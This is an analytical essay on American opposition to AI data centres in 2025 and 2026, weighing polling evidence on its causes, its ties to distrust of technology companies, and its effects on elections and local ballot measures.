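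Annenberg also found that frequent users of AI were more positive about it than non-users, but almost as likely to oppose data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. Yet 64% of non-users and 60% of frequent users opposed a local data centre. In Caltech's December 2025 survey, by contrast, moderate and heavy users of AI were noticeably more supportive of data centres than others. Perhaps heavy users turned against data centres during 2026, though the two surveys also used different questions.

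In Heatmap Pro's August poll, people were more willing to accept a coal power plant nearby than an AI data centre, according to a column in the Washington Examiner. A coal plant usually does far more damage to its neighbours' health, so local harm is a less convincing explanation for the opposition. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that opposition is mostly not about physical effects. It argues that people dislike AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then look for reasons to object.

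Masley can reply that people act on the harms they expect, even when they are mistaken. If so, accurate information should change some minds. Caltech's December survey tried something like this by telling a third of respondents that the Iowa data centre's monthly water use would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven typical golf courses. Another third learned that its electricity use equalled that of 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter. Opposition hardly changed, but this was a weak test, since neither 17 swimming pools nor 100,000 homes sounds reassuring.

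Polls that test favourable messages often report better results, but they usually measure how many people become more supportive, which is misleading. The Rainey Center, for example, found that 42% of voters became more supportive after learning that a data centre could bring upgrades to the grid. That figure can include people who move from strongly opposed to somewhat opposed and may still vote against the project. Masley withdrew one of his arguments after a reader pointed out that he had mistaken this kind of shift for a 31-point rise in support.

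### Are data centres standing in for AI?

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Fortune that when people oppose data centres that aren't near them, "what they oppose is AI." *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026), which reports his comment, also cites Milltown's finding that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre.

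That figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. Bove also reports that 8% of everyone Milltown surveyed knew of a data centre near their home, so opponents were about as likely as anyone else to know of one. Many more people live near one without knowing it. Pew found that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre. People who don't live near one can also worry about the effects of one that a company might build.

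Milltown also found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). So few people knew of a data centre nearby that distance could hardly have predicted much. The stronger link with attitudes to AI could run in either direction, since some people may dislike AI because of the data centres. An Associated Press poll covered in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year.

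Milltown's respondents mostly gave economic reasons. Rising energy bills worried 67% of them, and 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to companies. The second complaint is about both the AI industry and money, so it doesn't fit neatly under either explanation.

Public First provides better evidence that AI itself matters to people. It asked whether they wanted more data centres in America for various purposes. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favour and 24% against. For training AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% against. The question was about the whole country, so respondents had less reason to think about noise or traffic on their own street. Some may have known that AI data centres tend to be larger and use more power, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

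This also helps explain why Change Research found that mentioning AI made so little difference. People who hear only "data centre" can assume it is for AI. Public First instead compared named purposes, and found support 11 points lower for AI training than for banking and streaming. That drop is substantial, but much smaller than the 33-point rise in opposition that Heatmap Pro found in a year.

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres than other people. They are also more negative about other kinds of development, but by a much smaller margin, so general pessimism doesn't fully explain their opposition. Yet when Public First made people choose between possible data centres, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs.

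In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation of AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data centre in their community. If there were no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. If there were safety guardrails for AI, 38% wanted to keep it out and 47% would allow it. The institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) treats this as evidence that opposition depends less on the data centre itself than on the rules for AI.

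The 19-point difference shows that many voters want AI rules, but not that a lack of rules is why they oppose data centres. The phrase "no AI-specific rules" gives people a reason to refuse. A fairer test would include a third version that didn't mention rules and a fourth that offered a guarantee unrelated to AI, such as one on electricity bills. If that guarantee lowered opposition just as much, people might simply prefer a project with conditions to one without them.

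The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge data centres as part of the AI industry, but judge the other facilities on their own merits. The institute considers data centres essential to national security and wants to understand how to win public support for them.

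Ansolabehere came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks Americans judge data centres much as they judge other large industrial projects, by weighing the benefits against the burdens. In his survey, data centres were more popular than petrochemical plants but less popular than car factories and warehouses. Opinion was also much less hostile in November 2025 than the following June, when the Virginia researchers began their surveys. But the effects he measured did not include AI's influence on jobs or society, so his analysis could not separate a dislike of AI from other reasons for opposing data centres. If people who feared AI also expected a data centre to make local life worse, their fear would have shown up as a concern about quality of life.

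Opposition is also too widespread to come only from people who want the buildings somewhere else. In late August 2026, 51% of Americans said new data centres were bad for the country and 20% said they were good for it, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). That could reflect a dislike of AI, but it could equally reflect worries about the climate or electricity prices, which data centres affect well beyond their own neighbourhoods.

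### What would it take to buy support?

In October 2026 President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", claiming that unpopular data centres had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". In June the Virginia researchers had asked people how much they would want to be paid to accept a data centre. They told respondents to imagine that a technology company wanted to build one in their community and would give every resident a one-time tax rebate.

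Among the 2,642 people who did not already support a data centre, the median price for their support was $10,000. It was also $10,000 for those with household incomes below $75,000, but rose to $25,000 for incomes of $75,000 to $150,000 and $50,000 for incomes above that. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. If people meant what they told the researchers, that would raise support from about 17% to a little under 60%.

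Some people would probably refuse any realistic payment. Twenty-two percent of those who did not support a data centre would either refuse any payment or accept only one above $1 million. They might object to AI, or they might not want to live near a data centre.

The prices also suggest that people want compensation for more than their electricity bills. At $9 a month, $10,000 would cover the extra cost to a PJM household for more than 90 years. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents had good reason to ask for more than they would accept.

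## Did anger at Google and Meta carry over to AI?

Some people who want $10,000 or more to accept a data centre may not trust the company behind it. Years of resentment over privacy and market power may have made Americans readier to distrust AI and the companies building for it. The journalist Brian Merchant sees data centres, surveillance cameras and Meta's AI glasses as targets of one mass opposition to large technology companies. He calls the earlier techlash mild by comparison in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026).

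Anger at Google and Meta carried over to AI only if it turned more people against AI or data centres than would have opposed them anyway. The fact that many people disliked Facebook in 2018 and many dislike data centres now doesn't establish this. The earlier anger could have added to the opposition because the companies had already lost the public's trust, because the platforms' critics began criticising data centres too, or because opponents reused arguments that people already believed.

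### Trust in the companies

When Gallup first asked about confidence in large technology companies in 2020, 32% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot". The figure was 26% in 2022, 27% in 2024 and 20% in June 2026, the lowest so far, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). The share with very little confidence or none rose from 32% to 41% in the last year, and Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that no other institution on the list had a similar jump.

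About half of the decline in confidence in technology companies came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI companies started with a sceptical public. But Americans were losing confidence in most institutions. Between 2020 and 2026, confidence in the medical system fell from 51% to 28% and in public schools from 41% to 27%, both larger drops than for technology companies. Since 2023, however, confidence in technology companies has fallen six points, while the average for 14 other institutions has risen by one. The companies were selling AI and building data centres by then, so this later decline may be as much a result of the backlash as a cause of it.

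The American Institutional Confidence Poll goes back further, to mid-2018, when YouGov interviewed 5,400 people for it. YouGov interviewed 4,070 people in 2021, including 2,370 from the first round. The 2018 poll came a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but Amazon and Google were still the second and fourth most trusted institutions in it. By 2021 average confidence in Amazon, Google and Facebook had fallen by 13% to 18%, more than for any other institution, according to Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped*. The political scientists who ran the poll warned in 2023 that the new AI companies might lose the public's favour even faster.

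YouGov found in July 2026 that 71% of adults thought large technology companies and their chief executives had too much power, while 2% thought they had too little. Fewer than one in five trusted these companies to manage the development of AI, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies and wants limits on the largest, commissioned the poll. Nearly half the respondents trusted none of the institutions they were asked about, including Congress and small businesses, so some of the distrust is not specific to technology.

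In the same poll, 90% were concerned about how large corporations collect and use their personal data. Both views are so common that at least 70% of people must worry about their data and also not trust the companies with AI. This overlap isn't good evidence that anger at Google and Meta carried over to AI, because it would exist even if the two views were unrelated.

People who distrust "large technology companies" may also like the ones they use. Blue Rose Research, polling for a climate campaign, asked 4,655 people about individual companies in December 2025:

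| Company | Favourable | Unfavourable | Had not heard enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Amazon | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Facebook | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| xAI | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 8% | 13% | 79% |

The figures from Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) are evidence against the idea that AI companies inherited the platforms' bad reputation. Google was the most popular company in the table, even though two federal judges had ruled that it broke antitrust law. More people disliked OpenAI than liked it, although it had no part in those cases or in Cambridge Analytica. Still, people can like a search engine and think its owner is too powerful. When Blue Rose asked respondents whom they trusted to protect communities from data centres' harmful effects, only 26% chose Big Tech companies, the lowest share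 of the 11 groups listed.

### The platforms' critics take up data centres

The movement of people from one cause to the other is easier to trace. The AI Now Institute began in 2017 as a research centre at New York University and has long argued that a few companies hold too much power through their control of data and computing. Both of its executive directors had advised the Federal Trade Commission. The institute now helps residents fight individual data centres. Its *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*, part of a guide for local campaigns, recommends that councils limit any property tax break to three years and half the tax, and publish what each company receives. It gives the example of Henrico County, Virginia, which in 2025 raised its tax on data centre computers from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of value.

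The guide takes some of its proposals for state law from Good Jobs First, a subsidy tracker that had criticised the tax breaks for Amazon's planned headquarters in Queens. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also opposed the Queens deal before she introduced the House bill for a national moratorium on data centres. Her Senate ally, Bernie Sanders, proposed in 2018 to tax Amazon and other large employers for the public benefits their workers claimed. Concern about workers and public money, more than privacy, links both politicians' criticism of Amazon to their opposition to data centres.

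Before he took up the issue of data centres, Josh Hawley opened investigations of Google in 2017 and Facebook in 2018 as Missouri's attorney general, partly over how they handled personal data. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Greg Abbott of Texas, signed laws in 2021 to stop social media companies from removing certain users or posts. Both have since criticised data centres or surveillance technology, according to the Arizona Daily Star (2026).

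The Tech Oversight Project, which started in 2022 to campaign for antitrust laws against the platforms, has partly shifted its attention to AI. In a poll it commissioned in December 2025, 61% of voters said Big Tech had too much influence in Washington and 57% wanted states to be able to pass their own AI laws. The main findings in the group's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) cover jobs, children and the economy, but not data centres.

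These critics gave local opponents national attention and proposals to copy, but the movement grew out of residents' fights over individual projects. Politicians also follow their voters, so Hawley and Sanders might have taken up such a popular issue even if they had never criticised a technology platform.

### Old charges and new ones

The complaint about secrecy has changed least. Facebook did not tell users that Cambridge Analytica had their data, cities signed non-disclosure agreements to bid for Amazon's headquarters, and county officials now sign them for data centres. But people can resent a secret deal without remembering Facebook. Koyama and colleagues cite research in which backlash against data-sharing projects was more likely when people felt poorly informed or learned too late that a company was involved.

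Opponents still object that the public pays while a rich company profits. In Wisconsin, though, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn gave residents a better reason to doubt the jobs promised at Microsoft's Fairwater campus than anything Google or Meta did. The state offered Foxconn up to $3 billion in tax credits for a screen factory that was supposed to employ 13,000 people. It has produced about 1,100 jobs, according to Gizmodo's *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash*. Microsoft is building its campus partly on land that local governments had assembled for Foxconn.

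Critics have long accused technology companies of being too close to government, and that charge has grown stronger. They used to complain about how many people moved between Google and the Obama administration. In the Tech Oversight Project's poll, 54% of voters thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech and 26% did not. Opponents have since gained more examples, such as the Justice Department siding with xAI in the dispute over its gas turbines in Southaven.

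The economic complaints are mostly new. Google and Facebook were free to use, so critics had trouble showing what ordinary people had lost. Critics who blame data centres for higher electricity prices can point to household bills. Many people also fear that AI will take their jobs, and AI companies now buy so many memory chips that other electronics cost more. By the summer of 2026 Apple had raised the prices of some laptops and tablets by as much as 25%, and Microsoft was raising the price of its Xbox console by $100 to $150, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026).

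Concern about privacy, the central complaint of the techlash, has carried over to AI itself. Blue Rose asked how AI would affect 14 things, including the economy and the climate, and subtracted the share expecting harm from the share expecting benefit. Data privacy scored worst, at −50 points, followed by the number of jobs in the country at −49. People's own electric bills scored −20. Expectations about privacy and children's online safety were also among the most negative in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

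Yet opponents of data centres rarely mention privacy. It is not among the main arguments that Koyama and colleagues found on Reddit, and few people raise it at council meetings. This makes sense, because refusing a data centre does not stop the company from collecting residents' data. Someone who was angry about Cambridge Analytica has a reason to distrust a chatbot, but needs a further reason to oppose the building that runs it.

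Blue Rose Research also tested messages for candidates for governor, and the results don't suggest that earlier anger at technology platforms is easy to use against data centres. A message attacking Trump and "Big Tech billionaires" for building data centres raised support by 0.6 percentage points, less than most of the messages tested. A promise to protect children from AI, with parental controls that "we didn't have during the social media era", raised it by 1.3 points. The most effective message, about keeping humans in charge of important decisions, raised it by 1.9 points. These effects are all small, so the order could easily change in another test.

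### Years of low trust without much opposition

Americans had lost faith in the platforms long before they turned against data centres. In 2023, confidence in large technology companies was already down to 26%, yet 69% of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, according to The Spokesman-Review. In March 2025, 65% of voters nationally supported building data centres and 14% were opposed, Change Research found. By April 2026, support was about 36%. Confidence in technology companies fell by only four points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is within the polls' margin of error.

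Concern about AI doesn't follow the decline in trust closely either. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in late 2022, after the worst of the platforms' scandals. It reached 52% in summer 2023, after people had had a few months to try ChatGPT or read about it, and has hardly moved since. Low trust may have made people quicker to believe bad news about AI and data centres, but it didn't raise concern on its own.

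Age differences are another reason to doubt that distrust of technology companies drove opposition to data centres, since younger adults were more distrustful but, in one poll, less opposed. In Gallup's June poll, 56% of adults under 35 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of those aged 55 or over. Yet fewer than six in ten voters under 30 opposed a local data centre in a Fox News poll the same month, against roughly seven in ten of those over 65, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia did find intense opposition among young adults, so the age pattern may depend on the poll.

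One of the better pieces of evidence on the other side comes from the same Fox poll, in which 52% of voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the shift. But the 2019 poll came after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the 17-point rise was not an immediate reaction to it.

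### Republicans trust the companies more and still object

The share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in technology companies fell from 35% in 2020 to 17% in 2021, according to The Blaze's *Gallup poll shows decline in Republicans' confidence in Big Tech, big business* (2021). Social media platforms had just blocked Trump. Gallup's *Republican Confidence in Big Business Remains Scarce* (2023) gives that as one possible reason for the fall, along with companies' vaccination rules and their support for racial justice campaigns, none of which has much to do with privacy or monopoly.

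Republican confidence then recovered to 22% in 2023 and 29% in 2026, while Democratic confidence is now 13%. The Harris Poll (2026) found a similar reversal. Technology companies used to have better reputations among Democrats but now have better reputations among Republicans, who are also significantly more likely than Democrats to trust AI companies.

Republicans nevertheless turned against local data centres. In December 2025, 47% of Republican-leaning voters told Change Research that they supported building them in their area. By April 2026, 53% to 55% of Republicans were opposed. The two groups aren't defined in quite the same way, but polling by Politico and Public First also found growing opposition. Between January and July 2026, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 26% to 33% among Trump voters and from 33% to 53% among Harris voters, according to the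 Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

The carry-over explanation fits Democrats fairly well, since they trust the companies less than Republicans do and their opposition to data centres has grown faster. But they also care more about the climate and have watched Trump promote data centres, and either could explain the faster growth. The explanation fails for Republicans, at least in its simple form.

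### Developers nobody has heard of

Residents often can't be angry with a particular platform, because they don't know which company is behind the data centre. Officials may have signed non-disclosure agreements, and developers such as Beale Infrastructure, Tract and QTS are not widely known. Residents may be more suspicious of an unnamed company than a familiar one, but they would be reacting to the secrecy, and could react the same way to a secretive project in any industry.

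In the University of Virginia's experiment, 809 adults each considered either a data centre or one of three other facilities, within ten miles of home. The researchers included warehouses because warehouses bring Amazon to mind, as data centres bring AI to mind. People liked the warehouses best. They also rated warehouse builders the least likely to break promises or hurt the community, and data centre developers the most likely (Cole, 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*).

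Jobs seem to account for much of the difference. One in three people who considered a warehouse brought up jobs unprompted, always favourably. Only 15% of those who considered a data centre did, and a fifth of those were sceptical. Data centres were also the only facility that people expected to do more good farther from home. If Amazon's warehouses are welcome because they employ people, a connection with a large platform company isn't enough to turn a town against a building. The researchers never named a company, though, so some respondents may not have thought of Amazon.

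### Symbols or specific complaints?

Two academics interviewed for the article in the Arizona Daily Star disagreed about how much of the backlash is about the buildings themselves. Bernard Koch, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who studies AI, called data centres and surveillance cameras "potent symbols" of people's dislike of Big Tech, surveillance and the automation of jobs. David Karol, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, accepted that hostility to technology companies contributed, but said, "I wouldn't say most of the concern is about abstract attitudes about AI."

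Others across the political spectrum share Koch's view. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls data centres a highly visible target for Americans' anxiety about AI, Big Tech and the economy. In *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, Kutner (2026) quotes Maura Austin, one of the Virginia researchers, as saying people are "channeling that resistance into data centers". Pew found in April that living near an existing or planned centre made little difference to people's views, Axios reported. This is easier to explain if the centres are a symbol of wider concerns.

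Karol can cite opponents' stated concerns. The most common words in their answers to the Virginia researchers' own June survey were "water", "resources" and "environment". When Public First (2026) made people choose between concerns, they also chose resources and costs. Higher electricity bills affect people who live far from any data centre, so Pew's finding about distance doesn't rule out a specific complaint.

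Karol seems to explain better why a particular town resists a particular project, since residents mostly ask about wells, noise and bills. Koch better explains why hundreds of thousands of people would sign a petition about a project in Tennessee. But even if Koch is entirely right, people could see the data centres as symbols of AI and the jobs it threatens, with little of their anger coming from Cambridge Analytica or Google's search monopoly. His list includes Big Tech, surveillance and automation, and only the first two were grievances before the AI boom.

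### The revolt against Flock's cameras

Privacy did become a cause at council meetings in 2026, but over licence-plate cameras. Flock Safety runs a network of 120,000 of them in 49 states, which the company says scan 20 billion vehicles a month. The scans go into a database that police can search without a warrant. Flock says its cameras help to solve 700,000 crimes a year, and many police officials consider them essential.

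Anger grew after reports that immigration authorities had used the data, that officers had used it to stalk women, and that misread plates had led police to hold innocent people at gunpoint. About 100 local governments paused or cancelled their contracts in 2026, according to the campaign group DeFlock, although the company says far more are joining. Some people have cut cameras down or shot them. In Hendersonville, North Carolina, a conservative cattle farmer and a progressive neighbour campaigned together against the cameras. Hawley announced a congressional investigation, and Sanders promised a bill.

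Flock responded by cutting the time it keeps most data from 30 days to seven and requiring police forces to use a system that flags suspicious searches. Privacy campaigners had similarly asked Facebook to hold less data and increase supervision of the people who use it.

The revolt against Flock's cameras supports part of the idea that anger at Google and Meta carried over to AI, because it shows that Americans still care a lot about being tracked and will act when a local council can cancel the contract. Users angry with Facebook had no council that could do this for them. But Flock is neither a platform company nor a builder of data centres, and much of the anger is at the police and the federal government. A Republican congressman from Texas who opposes the cameras wrote about "Big Brother", a fear much older than anger at Silicon Valley. The campaigns against Flock and data centres also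 share local secrecy, bipartisan support and some of the same politicians, any of which could have helped them grow at the same time.

### Telling cause from coincidence

The American Institutional Confidence Poll measured how the same 2,370 people felt about Facebook, Google and Amazon in 2018 and 2021. A follow-up survey could ask them about AI and a local data centre. If anger at the platforms carried over, people who lost faith in the platforms early should be more opposed than others of the same age and party. The researchers should also check whether lost faith in banks or Congress predicts opposition equally well. If it does, the cause is a general distrust of institutions.

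A single survey can't show whether anger at technology companies carried over to AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses answers from 1,099 adults in 2023 to test whether trust in AI companies predicts support for slowing AI down, after adjusting for politics, income and education. This can establish a link, but not whether people distrusted the companies before they worried about AI or came to distrust them because of that worry.

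An experiment could describe the same data centre to everyone, with the same jobs, water use and taxes, but vary whether the builder is Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or an unknown firm. If people opposed Meta's data centre no more than the unknown firm's, old anger at Meta could not be adding much to the opposition.

Rauh and colleagues could also use their transcripts of 1,707 local meetings that discussed data centres to count how often residents mentioned privacy, monopoly or Facebook. They could compare how Meta's and Microsoft's projects were received before and after the New Mexico jury found against Meta in the Cambridge Analytica case. If residents hold the old scandals against new data centres, Meta's projects, but not Microsoft's, should have met more opposition since the verdict.

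## Did data centres change how people voted?

Opposition to data centres had reached the ballot by November 2025. Over the next year, voters rejected data centres in almost every direct vote and removed several local officials who had approved one. The evidence that the issue decided who won Congress or the governorships is much weaker.

### Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey

Georgia is one of the states where voters elect the utility regulators. In November 2025 two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, beat Republican commissioners with more than 60% of the vote. Both had campaigned on rising electricity bills while Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, was planning a huge expansion, mostly to serve data centres. But its customers were also paying for two nuclear reactors that had opened years late and billions of dollars over budget, so people who voted against higher bills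 were not necessarily voting against data centres.

Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey on the same day. Abigail Spanberger had said that data centres in Virginia should pay their fair share for power, and Mikie Sherrill had promised to freeze electricity rates in New Jersey. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) gave data centres some of the credit in all three states, though Fortune (2025) acknowledged that no exit poll had yet shown people voting with them in mind. Exit polls in both Virginia and New Jersey did point to another reason, as more people said they were voting to oppose President Trump than to support him (CBS News, 2025).

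John McAuliff, a Democrat who had campaigned against the spread of data centres, unseated a Republican state delegate in a Virginia district that includes part of Loudoun County. The issue may have helped him, but Democrats gained 13 seats in the House of Delegates the same day, so he might have won without it.

### Festus and Port Washington

In Festus, Missouri, a city of about 12,000 people, the council approved an agreement for a $6 billion data centre days before an election. On 7 April 2026, voters removed all four council members seeking re-election, half the council. Tomich (2026), in *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*, reported a surge in turnout and widespread frustration with how the council had approved the project.

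On the same day, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to require voter approval for city tax breaks to large developments. OpenAI and Oracle are building a $15 billion campus there, but the vote came too late to affect it. The measure also doesn't stop companies from building without a tax break.

These results are hard to attribute to a national swing. Krawczyk (2026) pointed out in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* that both cities are in counties that usually vote Republican. The Festus candidates also ran without party labels, and the dispute in each city was about a specific project that voters knew of.

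### The summer primaries

In August Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official on the left of the Democratic Party, won its nomination for Senate in Michigan against two better-connected rivals. He had held a rally outside the site of a large data centre in Saline Township. Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center backlash scrambles US midterm politics* credited the issue with defeating his rivals, but El-Sayed had also campaigned for government health insurance for everyone, and nobody has separated the effects of the two issues.

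Republicans were using the issue too. One won a House primary in Wyoming with advertisements attacking Silicon Valley billionaires. In Wisconsin the party's nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, began calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley", although Tiffany had praised the technology and voted to speed up construction earlier in the year.

By late August candidates in at least 21 races had mentioned data centres in television advertisements, and the two parties were almost level. Spending on such advertisements since January had passed $45 million by early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). By election day it had reached $311 million across 137 races, including $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) attributes these later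 figures to Climate Power, a clean-energy campaign group, which used data from the tracking firm AdImpact. The two totals may not cover the same races, and an advertisement that mentions data centres may be mostly about something else, but the increase is too large for either to explain.

### Why both parties moved

Candidates turned against data centres about as fast as voters did. The Washington Post analysed their online posts from 2024 to 2026 and found that comments on data centres went from mostly positive to strongly negative, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republicans became more negative than Democrats, even though a Republican president was the industry's most prominent supporter.

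The cost of living was probably the main reason candidates campaigned against data centres. Voters named it as a top concern, and electricity is one of the few household costs that state officials help to set. Candidates could also blame data centre companies without losing many votes. In the PJM region, they could point to a rise in capacity prices. El-Sayed promised "no rate hikes" in Michigan, but most of the state is outside PJM, so he had less evidence that data centres had already raised bills there. *People really effing hate data centers* (Gioino, 2026) noted that candidates in both parties blamed data centres anyway.

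Trump considers data centres essential to beating China in AI. In August he wrote that communities should refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". In September he complained of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*).

Many of Trump's voters, however, live in the rural counties where developers now want to build. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that some farmers and ranchers there joined forces with environmental groups on the left. In the New Mexico county that is getting Project Jupiter, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family ran for the county commission as a Republican. Republican candidates elsewhere had to disagree with either the president or these voters, and many disagreed with the president. The party's Senate campaign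 arm warned that data centres were a "sleeper issue" that could make it lose the seat in Ohio.

Democrats could easily attack an industry that Trump was promoting, but they disagreed about whether to stop data centres or make them pay. The building trades unions, important allies of the party, support many of the projects, and their leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said after the midterms that some parts of the country wanted the development and that a national ban was a bad idea.

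Most Democratic governors have chosen to set conditions on data centres rather than ban them. Climate Power counts at least 14 who have required, or proposed requiring, data centres to use clean energy and cover their own costs. Maine's legislature passed a data centre moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it made no exception for a data centre planned at a closed paper mill in Jay.

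### Texas, Pennsylvania and the search for a state moratorium

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who used to call his state the "epicenter" of AI development, was running for re-election when he ordered the pause on grid connections in August 2026. He also told regulators to make sure that data centres were not raising Texans' bills, and promised to seek tougher laws in 2027. The orders that Levy reports are narrower than the freeze on new projects described by Hürriyet Daily News, and a pause on grid connections doesn't in itself stop construction. Abbott's Democratic opponent wanted a moratorium until legislators passed stronger safeguards.

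Pennsylvania now makes developers pay for the infrastructure they need and meet tougher standards on water use, hiring and consulting residents. Its Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who had courted the industry, won another term in November. Virginia also imposed a new charge on data centres after a long budget fight over their tax exemption.

No state appears to have passed a moratorium into law. New York comes closest, but its pause is an order by the governor and covers only environmental permits. Ohio could go much further. A group called Conserve Ohio wants a vote in 2027 on amending the state constitution to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a quarter of the usual threshold for "hyperscale". Petitioners need signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last election for governor, so record turnout in November has raised the number they must collect, according to Kasler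 (2026) in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

### The federal moratorium bill

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws that provide for government review of AI products before their release, protect workers from losing out to AI, and keep data centres from raising utility bills or damaging the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules.

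These conditions make the national moratorium very different from a local one. A county can end its pause once it has rewritten its zoning code, but the national pause would last until Congress had regulated AI itself, which could take years. That might seem excessive to someone worried only about electricity bills, but the delay is useful to someone worried about AI because it would give companies that want to build data centres a strong reason to accept safety laws.

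Krawczyk called a national moratorium far-fetched in April. After the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress might now consider data centre moratoria. Trump would still have to sign one, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override his veto. New state restrictions are more likely, and Hashim reports Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US capacity.

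### Forty-one local measures

On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Opponents won whether they needed people to vote yes or no, so a habit of rejecting whatever is on the ballot can't explain the results.

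Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow a data centre on city land, and Janesville, Wisconsin, will now hold a vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Illinois had seven measures, some only advisory. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments, including data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the results by state.

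Ohio had more than half of the measures:

| What Ohio voters decided | Where | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans or tight limits on large data centres | 13 cities and villages | 13 | All passed |
| Zoning limits to protect farmland | Monroe and Sprigg townships | 2 | Both passed |
| Rezoning land for a data centre | Wilmington | 4 | About 80% against each |
| Blocking a campus under construction | Ashville | 1 | Passed |
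| Noise limits and financial guarantees before tax breaks | Perry | 1 | More than 87% in favour |

The list of measures comes from *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Some sources count fewer than 13 bans because a few of the measures are closer to restrictions. In Trenton, 80% voted for a ban. Organisers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect a smaller one already under construction nearby.

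Voters in Piqua banned data centres by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data centre a year earlier, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. A recall is unusually good evidence that an official lost their job over a particular issue, because its supporters have to give their reasons.

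These 41 places aren't representative of the country. A measure usually gets on the ballot after a dispute, so most of these places probably already had an organised opposition. But the margins were large, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

### Ohio and Michigan

Ohio's Senate race gave voters a clear choice on data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat the Republican senator, Jon Husted, who had courted data centres as lieutenant governor. Brown called him "the face of data centers" and promised to end the industry's tax breaks and make it pay for its utilities. Husted sponsored a bill to protect consumers from the cost of grid upgrades, but the bill failed.

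Brown had lost his Senate seat in 2024 by less than four percentage points, while Trump carried Ohio by 11, so he needed only a modest swing. Democrats got a much bigger one in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, winning in all three states after Trump had carried each by at least 13 points. Data centres may have helped Brown, but he could have won without the issue.

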